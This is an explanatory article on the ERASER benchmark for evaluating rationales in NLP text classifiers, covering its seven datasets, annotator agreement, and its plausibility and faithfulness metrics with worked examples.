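# The ERASER benchmark for rationales in text classification, and whether larger models agree better with human evidence

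## What is a rationale, and why was a benchmark for rationales built?

ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) is a natural language processing (NLP) benchmark that measures how well models that classify text can show the evidence for their answers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put together seven English datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each label, and proposed several ways to score the evidence a model marks. Researchers have since used the data to study questions such as whether larger models pick out the same evidence as people more often than smaller models do.

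A rationale is the part of an input text that a person or a model marks as the evidence for a label. For example, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reprint a film review labeled "negative". Its writer wonders after 15 minutes whether to leave the theater or sleep, but stays to the end and concludes "what a waste of time". A person asked to justify the label would probably mark "what a waste of time", and might add the part about leaving.

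Suppose a trained classifier also labels the review negative and highlights "waste". The highlight has high plausibility, which is how well a model's rationale agrees with what people mark or accept as evidence. But we don't know its faithfulness, which is how far a rationale reflects what the model relied on for its prediction. The model may have relied on "waste", or on a different word that happens to be common in the negative reviews in its training data.

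A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a separate component that is trained on human-written explanations and generates a justification for each of a classifier's decisions. The justifications tend to sound right because the component was trained to imitate human ones, but they need not reflect how the classifier reached its decisions.

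A rationale can also look implausible and still show what a classifier relied on. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, the paper's method traced the prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words are not evidence about religion, but the training data support the highlight: "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Anyone deciding whether to use this classifier would want to see that rationale.

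### How a model yields a rationale

One way is hard selection, a design in which one module picks out text and a second module predicts from that text alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an influential version. Their first module tags each word 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). The second receives only the kept words and makes the prediction. Lei and colleagues trained the two together to minimize the expected value of

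(prediction − true label)² + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between keeping and dropping).

The first term favors selections that suffice for a good prediction, the λ₁ term favors short ones, and the λ₂ term favors unbroken phrases over scattered words. No human rationales enter the training. On beer reviews with separate ratings for look, smell and so on, a suitable rationale for five stars for look would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". To test the system, Lei and colleagues used reviews in which annotators had noted which aspect each sentence described. Of the words that the system selected for appearance, 96% came from the right sentences, against 81% for a model based on attention and 38% for an older linear classifier. (A warning for readers of the originals: Lei and colleagues call the predicting module the "encoder", while DeYoung and colleagues give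 that name to the selecting one.)

The alternative is soft scoring, which means giving every token (a word or piece of a word) a continuous importance score while the model still reads the whole input. The highest-scoring tokens can then serve as the rationale. The scores come from an attribution method, a procedure that assigns each input token an importance score for a prediction. The original ERASER experiments used these:

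- Attention weights. Many neural networks compute a weight for each token, none of them negative and all summing to 1, and then add up the tokens' internal representations in those proportions, as Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, explain. It is tempting to read a large weight as a sign of importance, and the weights cost nothing extra to obtain.
- Gradients. A gradient measures how much the score for a class would move if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took the idea over from computer vision and ran into a limit: for "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the gradients of a simple network stressed only the second half, although the network correctly called the sentence very negative.
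- LIME. This method, from Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of a text with random words missing, records the classifier's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, in which the copies closest to the original count most. The linear model's weights are the importance scores. LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier.

### From annotators' highlights to the dispute over attention

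Researchers first collected human rationales to train classifiers, not to check explanations. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted to reduce the number of labeled examples needed. They reasoned that an annotator who has read a film review closely enough to label it can also mark the reasons for the label with modest extra effort, though this roughly doubled the time for most of their annotators. The annotators were asked to mark words that would tell someone to see the film or not to see it, but they did not need to go out of their way to mark everything. For each marked passage, the researchers made a "contrast example" by removing that passage from a copy of the review, and they trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With the largest training set, accuracy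 rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

In a side experiment in the same work, cutting the rationales out of the training reviews made the resulting classifier worse, as expected, but training on the rationales alone made it even worse. The test reviews were complete, so a mismatch between training and test text may explain part of the loss. But the result suggests that the unmarked text also contained usable evidence. A model that uses such text and includes it in its rationale will score lower on plausibility, which measures agreement with human highlights, without being less accurate or faithful.

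By 2019, attention was a standard component of NLP models, and papers often presented maps of attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace tested this practice, mainly on recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. They argued that if attention is a faithful explanation, its weights should correlate with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. Neither held consistently. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients, one such measure, was 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement, and around 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. For the review quoted above, the network's attention fell on "waste" and its output was 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale. Jain and Wallace then constructed a different set of weights, concentrated on "was", and left the rest of the network unchanged.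 The output was again 0.01, so the two sets of weights could not both identify the word responsible for it. They conceded that gradients are not a ground truth and that a prediction may have several legitimate explanations.

Serrano and Smith independently reached a similar view. They set attention weights to zero, starting with the largest, until the classifier changed its decision. If large weights mark what matters, a few removals should be enough. Yet for ten of the 16 models that take a word's context into account, removing items in order of gradient changed the decision with fewer removals in over half of the test cases. Attention still beat a random order in many cases, so they call it a noisy predictor of importance.

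Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had swapped in new weights by hand, one text at a time, whereas a network learns its attention together with all its other parts. They instead trained whole networks to match the original's predictions using different attention weights. This was still possible, though the weights could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's experiment. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model reached an F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the substitutes. The substitutes also did much worse on two of the other three datasets. So the original attention had captured something about which words matter, even if it was not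 the only pattern compatible with the predictions. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's terms, attention offers "an" explanation but not "the" explanation, and whether that is enough depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness.

The experiments mostly concerned small recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out. Their results may not apply to Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, which have many attention mechanisms.

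The studies are also hard to compare. Lei and colleagues measured overlap with annotated sentences in beer reviews. Serrano and Smith counted removals on product reviews and Yahoo questions, with no human highlights. Jain and Wallace computed correlations on another group of tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter reused some of those tasks but set two aside because a network with its attention fixed at equal weights did almost as well on them, so the learned attention contributed little. A researcher with a new method could pick any of these tests, and a good result on one would be little evidence of good results on the others.

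### What ERASER took from GLUE, and what it left out

DeYoung and colleagues, a group from Northeastern University and Salesforce Research that included Jain and Wallace, built ERASER to deal with this. They wrote that differences in datasets and metrics had made it difficult to compare methods and track progress. Salesforce's *ERASER*, a plain-language announcement by the same group, adds that people do not agree on what "interpretability" means, and that this had left the field with no standard way to evaluate it. DeYoung and colleagues' *ERASER* (2020) first appeared as a preprint in 2019, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it in the proceedings of its July 2020 meeting.

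DeYoung and colleagues modelled ERASER on GLUE, a benchmark for general language understanding. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) had built GLUE from nine existing tasks and added a website where anyone could submit a system for scoring. DeYoung and colleagues credited GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE with driving rapid progress, and hoped that a similar collection would do the same for interpretable NLP. They too reused existing datasets, converting them to one format and fixing the division into training, validation and test data. They also paid for fuller annotation of part of the test data where the original annotators had marked only some of the evidence.

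The GLUE website ranks systems by their average score over all tasks. DeYoung and colleagues did not copy this approach for ERASER. They preferred to call their leaderboard a "results board" and wrote that "we do not privilege any one metric". In their view, the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use. An auditor who suspects a classifier of relying on message headers needs faithfulness, while a doctor who wants to go straight to the relevant sentence of a long trial report may care more about plausibility. They also considered the metrics unsettled, which was part of the reason they released the test sets publicly, whereas Wang and colleagues kept some of GLUE's test labels private.

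ERASER therefore has no overall score. A claim that a small model "matches" a large one on ERASER has no clear meaning unless the reader knows which metric was used, and above all whether it measures a rationale's agreement with human evidence or the model's reliance on that rationale.

### Faithfulness without human approval

Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often confuse these two properties, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, worse than one that looks wrong and makes the judge cautious.

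Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Correct labels should not be used to judge it either, because a model's mistakes also have causes, and a faithful rationale has to reveal them. Nor does an improvement in users' decisions show that a rationale is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the classifier at the right moments and perform better, though the highlights reveal nothing about how it works. By this argument, even a very close match with human rationales is not evidence of faithfulness. ERASER measures faithfulness separately from agreement with human rationales, by comparing a model's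 own predictions before and after text is removed.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against trusting any claim that a method is interpretable by design, since researchers had once said this of attention. This rule is hard to reconcile with ERASER, where DeYoung and colleagues treat hard selection as "inherently faithful" and report only agreement with people for such models. Their reason is that the predicting module cannot use words it never received, which is certain at least when the two modules are independent. But this does not explain why the selecting module chose those words, or which of them decided the prediction.

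Jacovi and Goldberg also object to all-or-nothing verdicts, in which critics typically find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. They argue that every method will eventually fail such a test, because an explanation simplifies a model and must depart from it on some inputs. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, since a method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They give no formula for this and leave it as an open problem. ERASER's faithfulness scores do come in degrees, but they rely on erasing text. Jacovi and Goldberg trace erasure tests to an assumption they do not endorse, that the parts of a text contribute to a prediction independently of one another. This assumption fails for a phrase like "not bad", where the effect of "bad" depends on "not".

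## What do the seven datasets contain, and how far do annotators agree?

A plausibility score depends on who marked the text and what instructions they had. DeYoung and colleagues took the seven datasets from earlier projects that used different annotators and instructions. The table gives their figures, with the longest texts first. The last column is the share of the training text that people marked.

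| Dataset | Task | Labels | Items | Average length (tokens) | Unit marked | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Find how a treatment affected an outcome in a clinical trial | Significant increase, significant decrease, no significant difference | 9,889 | 4,761 | Span | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | Yes, no | about 10,700 | 3,583 | Paragraph | 6.6% |
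| Movie Reviews | Judge whether a review is favorable | Positive, negative | 2,000 | 774 | Span | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Check a claim against a Wikipedia text | Supported, refuted | 110,190 | 327 | Sentence | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Judge a proposed answer to a question about a passage | True, false | 32,091 | 303 | Sentence | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | Five answer options | 10,917 | 28 | Word | 26.6% |
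| e-SNLI | Decide how two sentences relate | Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 568,939 | 16 | Word | 27.3% |

Each Evidence Inference item pairs a full journal article about a randomized trial with a prompt that names a treatment, an alternative and an outcome. For *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019), Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues hired doctors to write the prompts, answer them and mark a supporting snippet. In two-thirds of the articles, different prompts have different answers, since a drug may change one outcome but not another. The right evidence therefore depends on the prompt as well as the article.

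An e-SNLI item is a pair of short sentences. It is labelled "entailment" if the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts a second sentence in which the adult is empty-handed.

Several of these projects collected their marks for purposes other than judging a model's explanations. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) note that the marks in MultiRC served to check that each question needed more than one sentence to answer. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) mainly wanted written explanations, and had workers highlight words first to guide their writing. Workers had to highlight at least one word of the premise for entailment and at least one word in each sentence for contradiction,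 but for neutral pairs they were allowed to highlight words only in the hypothesis, the second sentence. Any premise words that a model highlights in a neutral pair therefore count as errors, even if the model relied on them. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that only a written explanation can really justify a neutral label.

Annotators for CoS-E (Commonsense Explanations) also highlighted text and then wrote explanations, but with fewer quality checks. In one version, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different questions, probably because one worker kept submitting it. ERASER uses only the highlights, so this problem does not affect it directly, but the highlights may also have been made carelessly.

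### What DeYoung and colleagues changed

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) and BoolQ (Boolean Questions) changed the most. For the original FEVER, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia and check them against the introductions of its pages. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues removed the "not enough info" class, which has no evidence to mark, and claims whose evidence came from more than one document. Systems had to search Wikipedia for the right pages in the original task, but in ERASER they receive a single text.

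*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, an annotator chose one Wikipedia passage with enough information to answer it, and models were given that passage, which averaged 108 tokens. ERASER makes the task harder by giving the model the whole article and treating the passage as the evidence it should find. The original release did not include the articles, so DeYoung and colleagues searched a Wikipedia archive from December 20, 2018 for the closest match to each passage. They discarded questions whose best match had a similarity score below 90, which left about 10,700 of the original 16,000. Since the marked evidence is a whole paragraph, a model that highlights only the decisive sentence will miss most of it.

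The other datasets needed less work. In MultiRC, each candidate answer became a separate true-or-false item, but annotators had marked evidence for the question as a whole, so the same sentences count as evidence for right and wrong candidates. The 4,848 test items come from only 83 passages, so they are far from independent. In Evidence Inference and CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues removed items whose marks they could not locate in the text. ERASER contains the earlier version of Evidence Inference, which *Evidence Inference 2.0* (2020) later enlarged by 25%. For e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues stored the two sentences of a pair as separate documents, which is why they list 911,938 training items in one place and 549,309 in another.

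The public test sets include the labels and rationales. Some of the datasets belonged to benchmarks with hidden test labels, so DeYoung and colleagues made new test sets for these from the original validation data. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, offers a copy of ERASER's MultiRC that includes every test item. Public test data make results easy to check, but researchers can also tune their methods to them, and the web text used to train a language model may include the answers. DeYoung and colleagues planned to collect new annotations for hidden tests.

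### Enough evidence, or all of it?

An annotator who has to justify a label can stop after marking enough evidence for it. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and declines to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase is enough to show that the review is negative. Exhaustive annotation, the marking of all the evidence for a label, would include the second phrase too. (DeYoung and colleagues call this "comprehensive" annotation, but comprehensiveness is also the name of one of their faithfulness metrics.)

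Two common measures of agreement are affected when annotators mark only some of the evidence. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted tokens that people also marked. Recall is the share of the tokens people marked that the model also highlighted. Suppose a review contains 40 tokens of evidence, of which an annotator marked 20. A model that highlights all 40 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 50%. A model that highlights just the annotator's 20 also has a recall of 100%, although it missed half of the evidence. A model that highlights the other 20 scores zero on both measures.

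To measure how much evidence FEVER's annotators had missed, Thorne and colleagues took 1% of the data and asked experts to search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence, with no suggested time limit. The regular annotators had found 72% of this evidence. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. After a 2018 contest, volunteers reviewed the competing systems' output and found 308 more valid sets of evidence, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018). Less evidence is probably missing from ERASER's version, where only evidence within one document counts.

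Annotators also differ in how much evidence they select. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which describes a related dataset that includes tables, reports that for 27% of claims, one annotator selected only part of the evidence that another selected.

Researchers disagree about which ERASER datasets are exhaustively annotated. DeYoung and colleagues consider FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI more or less exhaustive by default. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, do not expect FEVER to be exhaustive, and the experts' search supports them. Wiegreffe and Marasović dispute e-SNLI, because its rules excluded the premise of neutral pairs and because Camburu and colleagues accepted explanations that gave just one reason for a neutral or contradictory pair. Low precision on FEVER or e-SNLI may therefore mean that the model found evidence the annotators left out.

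### The exhaustive annotation that ERASER added

The fuller annotation that DeYoung and colleagues paid for covers some of the texts in the other three datasets:

- **Movie Reviews:** Two fluent English speakers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, marked the 200 test reviews. They took about 5 minutes per review and earned $8.50 an hour.
- **BoolQ:** Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, marked 199 test articles, with three workers for each. They received $1.50 per article and took 21 minutes on average, which comes to about $4.30 an hour. DeYoung and colleagues had expected the task to be quicker and wrote that the low rate was unintended.
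- **Evidence Inference:** Four medical professionals, also from Upwork, marked 125 articles, with one person for each. An article took 31 minutes and cost $13 on average.

The sampled BoolQ articles were 800 to 1,500 tokens long, much shorter than the dataset's average, so they provide little evidence about how people mark the longest articles.

Exhaustive marks cover far more text than the original ones. They make up 19.1% of the text in 50 validation film reviews, compared with 7.5% for the original marks in the other 150. For Evidence Inference, the figures are 4.5% and 1.4%. Scoring against the original marks could therefore penalise a model that makes no mistakes. If the original marks in the film reviews all fall within the exhaustive ones, a model that highlights exactly the exhaustive evidence would have perfect recall against the original marks but a precision of only about 39%.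 Its token F1, the harmonic mean of the two, would be roughly 0.56.

### How far annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tokens on which two annotations agree, with both marking the token or both leaving it unmarked, and pₑ is the share expected if each annotation had the same proportion of tokens marked, but chosen at random. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

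The correction matters because most tokens are unmarked. If two people each mark 10% of a text at random, they will agree on 82% of the tokens (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they instead agree on 93%, kappa is (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.61, and each person marked only 65% of the tokens the other marked.

| Dataset | Kappa | Token F1 | Texts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.871 | 24 | ERASER team against existing marks |
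| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 | 9,807 | Each of three annotators against their majority |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 | 99 | ERASER team against existing marks |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 0.799 | 96 | Each of two annotators against their majority |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.654 | 100 | ERASER team against existing marks |
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.617 | 199 | Each of three annotators against their majority |
| Evidence Inference | none | none | none | none |

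DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement as substantial or better on all the datasets they measured, but the highest figure, for FEVER, comes from only 24 texts. Where they compared annotators with a majority, each annotator's own vote counted toward it, which raises the score. In the film reviews, the "majority" of two people seems to be the tokens that both marked, since individuals had an average recall of 0.989 against it. Their average precision was 0.693. If so, comparing the two people directly would give a token F1 of at most about 0.69, well below the reported 0.799.

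Agreement was lower in a separate study of BoolQ, *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues, 2021). The study gave five full-time annotators a shared sample of questions and compared each annotator with the one who had best matched the consensus in a pilot. The F1 was 0.498, even though two annotators only had to mark something in the same sentence to agree. The annotators had to work out the answers themselves, and some of the disagreement was about those answers. For 19% of the shared questions, most annotators found no answer in the text.

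But ERASER's figures are not unusually low. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports rationale agreement of 0.49 and 0.62 for two hate-speech datasets, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

For Evidence Inference, DeYoung and colleagues expected high agreement because the annotators were medical experts, but they never had two of them exhaustively mark the same article. Expertise alone may not ensure high agreement, since three doctors who answered the same 93 prompts in a pilot by Lehman and colleagues had an alpha of only 0.58. It rose to 0.84 after they received personal feedback and revised their answers. Both figures measure agreement on the answers, and Lehman and colleagues report no agreement figures for the marked snippets.

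Human agreement roughly indicates how high a model can be expected to score. On BoolQ's exhaustive marks, a person reaches an F1 of about 0.62 against a majority that includes their own vote, so a model with a similar score agrees with the group about as well as one of its members does. But a model trained on many people's marks could learn what they have in common and match the majority better than any individual does. It could also gain points without getting better at finding evidence, by learning annotation rules such as the ban on highlighting the premise in neutral e-SNLI pairs.

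A model may also lose points for good evidence that the annotators did not mark. For this reason, Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting several sets of marks per item wherever people may reasonably differ. They add that annotators' backgrounds can influence what they mark.

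## How does ERASER score a rationale?

DeYoung and colleagues score a model's answers separately from its rationales. For the answers, they report accuracy on CoS-E and macro-averaged F1 (the average of the labels' F1 scores) on the other six datasets. They measure the plausibility of rationales with IOU F1, token F1 and AUPRC, and their faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### Agreement on spans and tokens

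The simplest test of agreement is whether the model and a person marked exactly the same span, meaning an unbroken run of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues considered this too harsh, because one extra token ruins an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning. They turned instead to intersection over union (IOU), a measure from computer vision that gives credit for partial matches:

IOU = (number of tokens in both spans) / (number of tokens in at least one of the spans)

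Suppose a person marks tokens 3 to 7 of a text. If a model marks tokens 4 to 7, the two spans share four tokens and together cover five, so the IOU is 4/5, or 0.8. If a model marks tokens 6 to 9, the spans share only tokens 6 and 7 and together cover seven, so the IOU is 2/7, or about 0.29.

IOU F1 turns these numbers into yes-or-no decisions. A predicted span counts as a match if its IOU with any human span is more than 0.5, so "4 to 7" is a match and "6 to 9" is not. Precision is then the share of the model's spans that match a human span, recall is the share of human spans that the model matched, and

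F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a person marks three phrases in a film review and a model marks four, two of which match, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and IOU F1 is 0.57. Two separate predictions cannot both match the same human-marked phrase, because each would have to cover more than half of it.

Token F1 ignores spans and applies the same formula to individual tokens. The model that marked tokens 4 to 7 has a precision of 1, because the person marked all four, and a recall of 0.8, because it found four of the person's five. Its token F1 is 0.89. The model that marked tokens 6 to 9 has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.4, so its token F1 is 0.44. It gets some credit for the two tokens that the person also marked, whereas its IOU F1 is zero.

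The table adds two more models for the same ten-token text.

| Tokens the model marks | IOU with the human span | IOU F1 | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 | 0.80 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 6 to 9 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 to 4 and 6 to 7 | 0.40 for each span | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 to 10 (everything) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

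The model that skips token 5 does as well on token F1 as the one that marks tokens 4 to 7. But the gap splits its rationale into two short spans, and neither passes the threshold. IOU F1 therefore penalizes scattered highlights heavily. In the original experiments, one model had a token F1 of 0.322 on film reviews but an IOU F1 of only 0.012.

The model that marks the whole text gets a token F1 of 0.67 without separating the evidence from the rest. If people marked a share *p* of a text, marking all of it gives a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so token F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). With the average shares in ERASER's training data, this is about 0.42 on CoS-E and 0.03 on Evidence Inference. A token F1 of 0.4 would therefore be weak on CoS-E but strong on Evidence Inference.

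Marking everything also gives an IOU of exactly 0.5, which is not a match because DeYoung and colleagues require "more than" 0.5. How the code handles an IOU of exactly 0.5 could affect results on e-SNLI, where the marked spans average only 1.8 tokens. If a person marks two neighboring words and the model marks one of them, the IOU is 0.5, and a program that accepts this as a match would give the model an IOU F1 of 1 instead of 0.

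The threshold makes little difference when both people and models mark whole sentences. *FiD-Ex* (2020), which describes a method for training text-generating models to extract rationales, reports both IOU F1 and an F1 that counts only exact sentence matches, and the two scores were very similar for its models.

The threshold matters much more when a model selects text in different units from the annotators. The marked phrases in the film reviews average about 8 tokens, while the sentences average 21. A model that can select only whole sentences would typically have an IOU of 8/21, or 0.38, even when it picks the right sentence, which is too low to count as a match. Its token F1 would be 0.55. BoolQ has the opposite problem, because the marked paragraphs average 110 tokens and the sentences about 20. A model that selects one sentence from the right paragraph has an IOU of 0.18 and a token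 F1 of 0.31. In both cases, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model located the evidence poorly.

Token F1 also depends on how it is averaged across texts. The code of ferret, a later toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes two methods and attributes both to ERASER's own code. Macro-averaging takes the mean of the F1 scores for each text, so every text counts equally. Micro-averaging pools the tokens from all texts before calculating F1, so texts with more marked tokens count more. Suppose a model has a token F1 of 0.89 on a short text, as in the example above. On a long article, the model and a person each mark 100 tokens but agree on only 20, for an F1 of 0.20. The macro average is 0.54 and the micro average is 0.23. DeYoung and colleagues do not say which one their results use.

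### Agreement for importance scores

Soft scoring gives every token a number, so a researcher has to choose a cutoff before calculating IOU F1 or token F1. *ferret* (2022), the paper that introduced the toolkit, points out that both metrics reflect only this one cutoff. To avoid the choice, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). They lower the cutoff in steps, so that more tokens enter the rationale, and record precision and recall at each step. They then plot precision against recall, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. A method gets the maximum score of 1 if it ranks every token people marked above every token they didn't.

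In the same ten-token text, a method might give its four highest scores to tokens 4 to 7, its fifth highest to token 9 and its sixth highest to token 3. Precision stays at 1 as the first four tokens are added, and recall reaches 0.8. Token 9 is an error, so precision falls to 0.8 while recall stays the same. Token 3 then raises recall to 1 and precision to 5/6, or about 0.83. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.96. The area depends only on the order of the tokens, so doubling all the scores would not change it.

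An AUPRC means little without its chance level, the score that a random ordering of the tokens would get. At any cutoff, a random selection of tokens contains roughly the same share of marked tokens as the whole text, so precision stays near that share as recall rises, and the area under the curve is also close to it. DeYoung and colleagues measured the chance level by giving tokens random scores and averaging over 10 runs.

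| Dataset | AUPRC of a random order | Share of training text marked |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.014 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | 0.259 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | 0.244 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | 0.186 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 27.3% |

An AUPRC of 0.5 is about 36 times the chance level on Evidence Inference, but below chance on CoS-E. One way to compare scores across the two datasets is to correct for chance as Cohen's kappa does, using (score − chance) / (1 − chance). DeYoung and colleagues report an AUPRC for attention of 0.506 on Evidence Inference and 0.606 on CoS-E, which become 0.50 and 0.03 after the correction. On CoS-E, attention therefore agreed with people hardly better than a random order would, even though its uncorrected score was higher there.

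For the datasets with long texts, the chance levels are close to the marked shares. The film reviews are an exception, probably because the test reviews have exhaustive marks, which cover about twice as much text as the original ones. In short texts, a random order often puts a marked token near the top by luck, which raises the average. This explains the figure for e-SNLI but not the one for CoS-E. For a text of 28 tokens with seven or eight marked, the expected score is only about 0.35. DeYoung and colleagues do not explain why they found 0.594, so it is safest to compare any CoS-E result with a random baseline run through the same code.

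### Removing the rationale, or everything else

The agreement metrics require human rationales but no access to the classifier. To measure faithfulness, which requires the classifier but no human rationales, DeYoung and colleagues remove text, run the classifier again and see how its prediction changes. The idea of removing the rationale comes from Zaidan and colleagues, who did this to create contrast examples for training.

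Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class after reading the full text *x*. Let *r* be the rationale, and let *x* \ *r* be the text without it. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* \ *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

Both metrics use the probability of the class that the model predicted from the full text, even if the model would choose another class after the text is changed. Suppose a classifier calls a film review negative with a probability of 0.90. Without the rationale, the probability of "negative" falls to 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. With the rationale alone, the probability is 0.86, so sufficiency is 0.04. Both are good results. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the rationale, and low sufficiency means that the rationale alone was almost enough for the same prediction. A lower sufficiency score therefore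 indicates a rationale that is more sufficient in the ordinary sense, which makes the metric easy to misread.

Neither formula uses the correct label or the human rationale. If the classifier is wrong about the review, the scores measure how well the rationale explains the mistake. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to use correct labels when evaluating faithfulness.

Both scores can range from −1 to 1. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale makes the model more confident in its prediction. If the probability of "negative" rises from 0.90 to 0.95 without the rationale, comprehensiveness is −0.05, and the highlighted words were probably not the reason for the prediction. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. This can happen when a mostly hostile review also praises the lead actor. If keeping only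 the rationale removes that praise and raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.97, sufficiency is −0.07.

It is less clear whether a sufficiency score of −0.07 is better than 0. Under ERASER's rule, lower scores are better. But a negative score means the model gives its prediction a higher probability from the rationale alone than from the full text, so the rationale does not reproduce the original prediction exactly. The ferret code labels sufficiency as a metric where lower is better, with a minimum of −1, but also lists 0 as the best value.

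ERASER's sufficiency formula does not establish how much the model used a rationale, although DeYoung and colleagues describe sufficiency in their announcement of the benchmark as the extent to which the model "actually used" it. Suppose a review contains two strongly negative phrases and the classifier relied on only one. The other phrase might still be enough on its own for a confident "negative" prediction, and would then get an excellent sufficiency score.

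Repeated evidence can also make the two metrics disagree. Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for a review with two damning phrases, and two methods propose different rationales:

- One method highlights the whole of the first phrase. This phrase alone gives 0.88, but removing it still leaves 0.85, because the other phrase remains. Sufficiency is 0.02 and comprehensiveness is 0.05.
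- The other method highlights the key word in each phrase. These two words alone give 0.60, and removing them leaves 0.50. Sufficiency is 0.30 and comprehensiveness is 0.40.

The whole phrase scores better on sufficiency, and the two key words score better on comprehensiveness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals are possible, and that each of the two metrics can also conflict with a third, infidelity, which measures how well importance scores predict the size of the change in a model's output when the input changes. In their view, choosing a metric means choosing what a rationale is meant to show about the model, so the choice must be justified for the intended use.

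### How long should the rationale be?

Both faithfulness scores depend on the length of the rationale. A method that highlights the entire text gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because the rationale is identical to the full input. Its comprehensiveness will probably be high too, since removing the rationale leaves no text. A comparison between methods is fair only if they highlight the same amount of text.

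Because an attribution method does not set a length for its rationale, DeYoung and colleagues take the *k* highest-scoring tokens, where *k* is the average length of a human rationale in the dataset. That average is about 7 tokens in CoS-E, while the original marks in the film reviews cover roughly 70 tokens per review. The resulting score measures how much the prediction changes when the model loses as much text as people typically mark.

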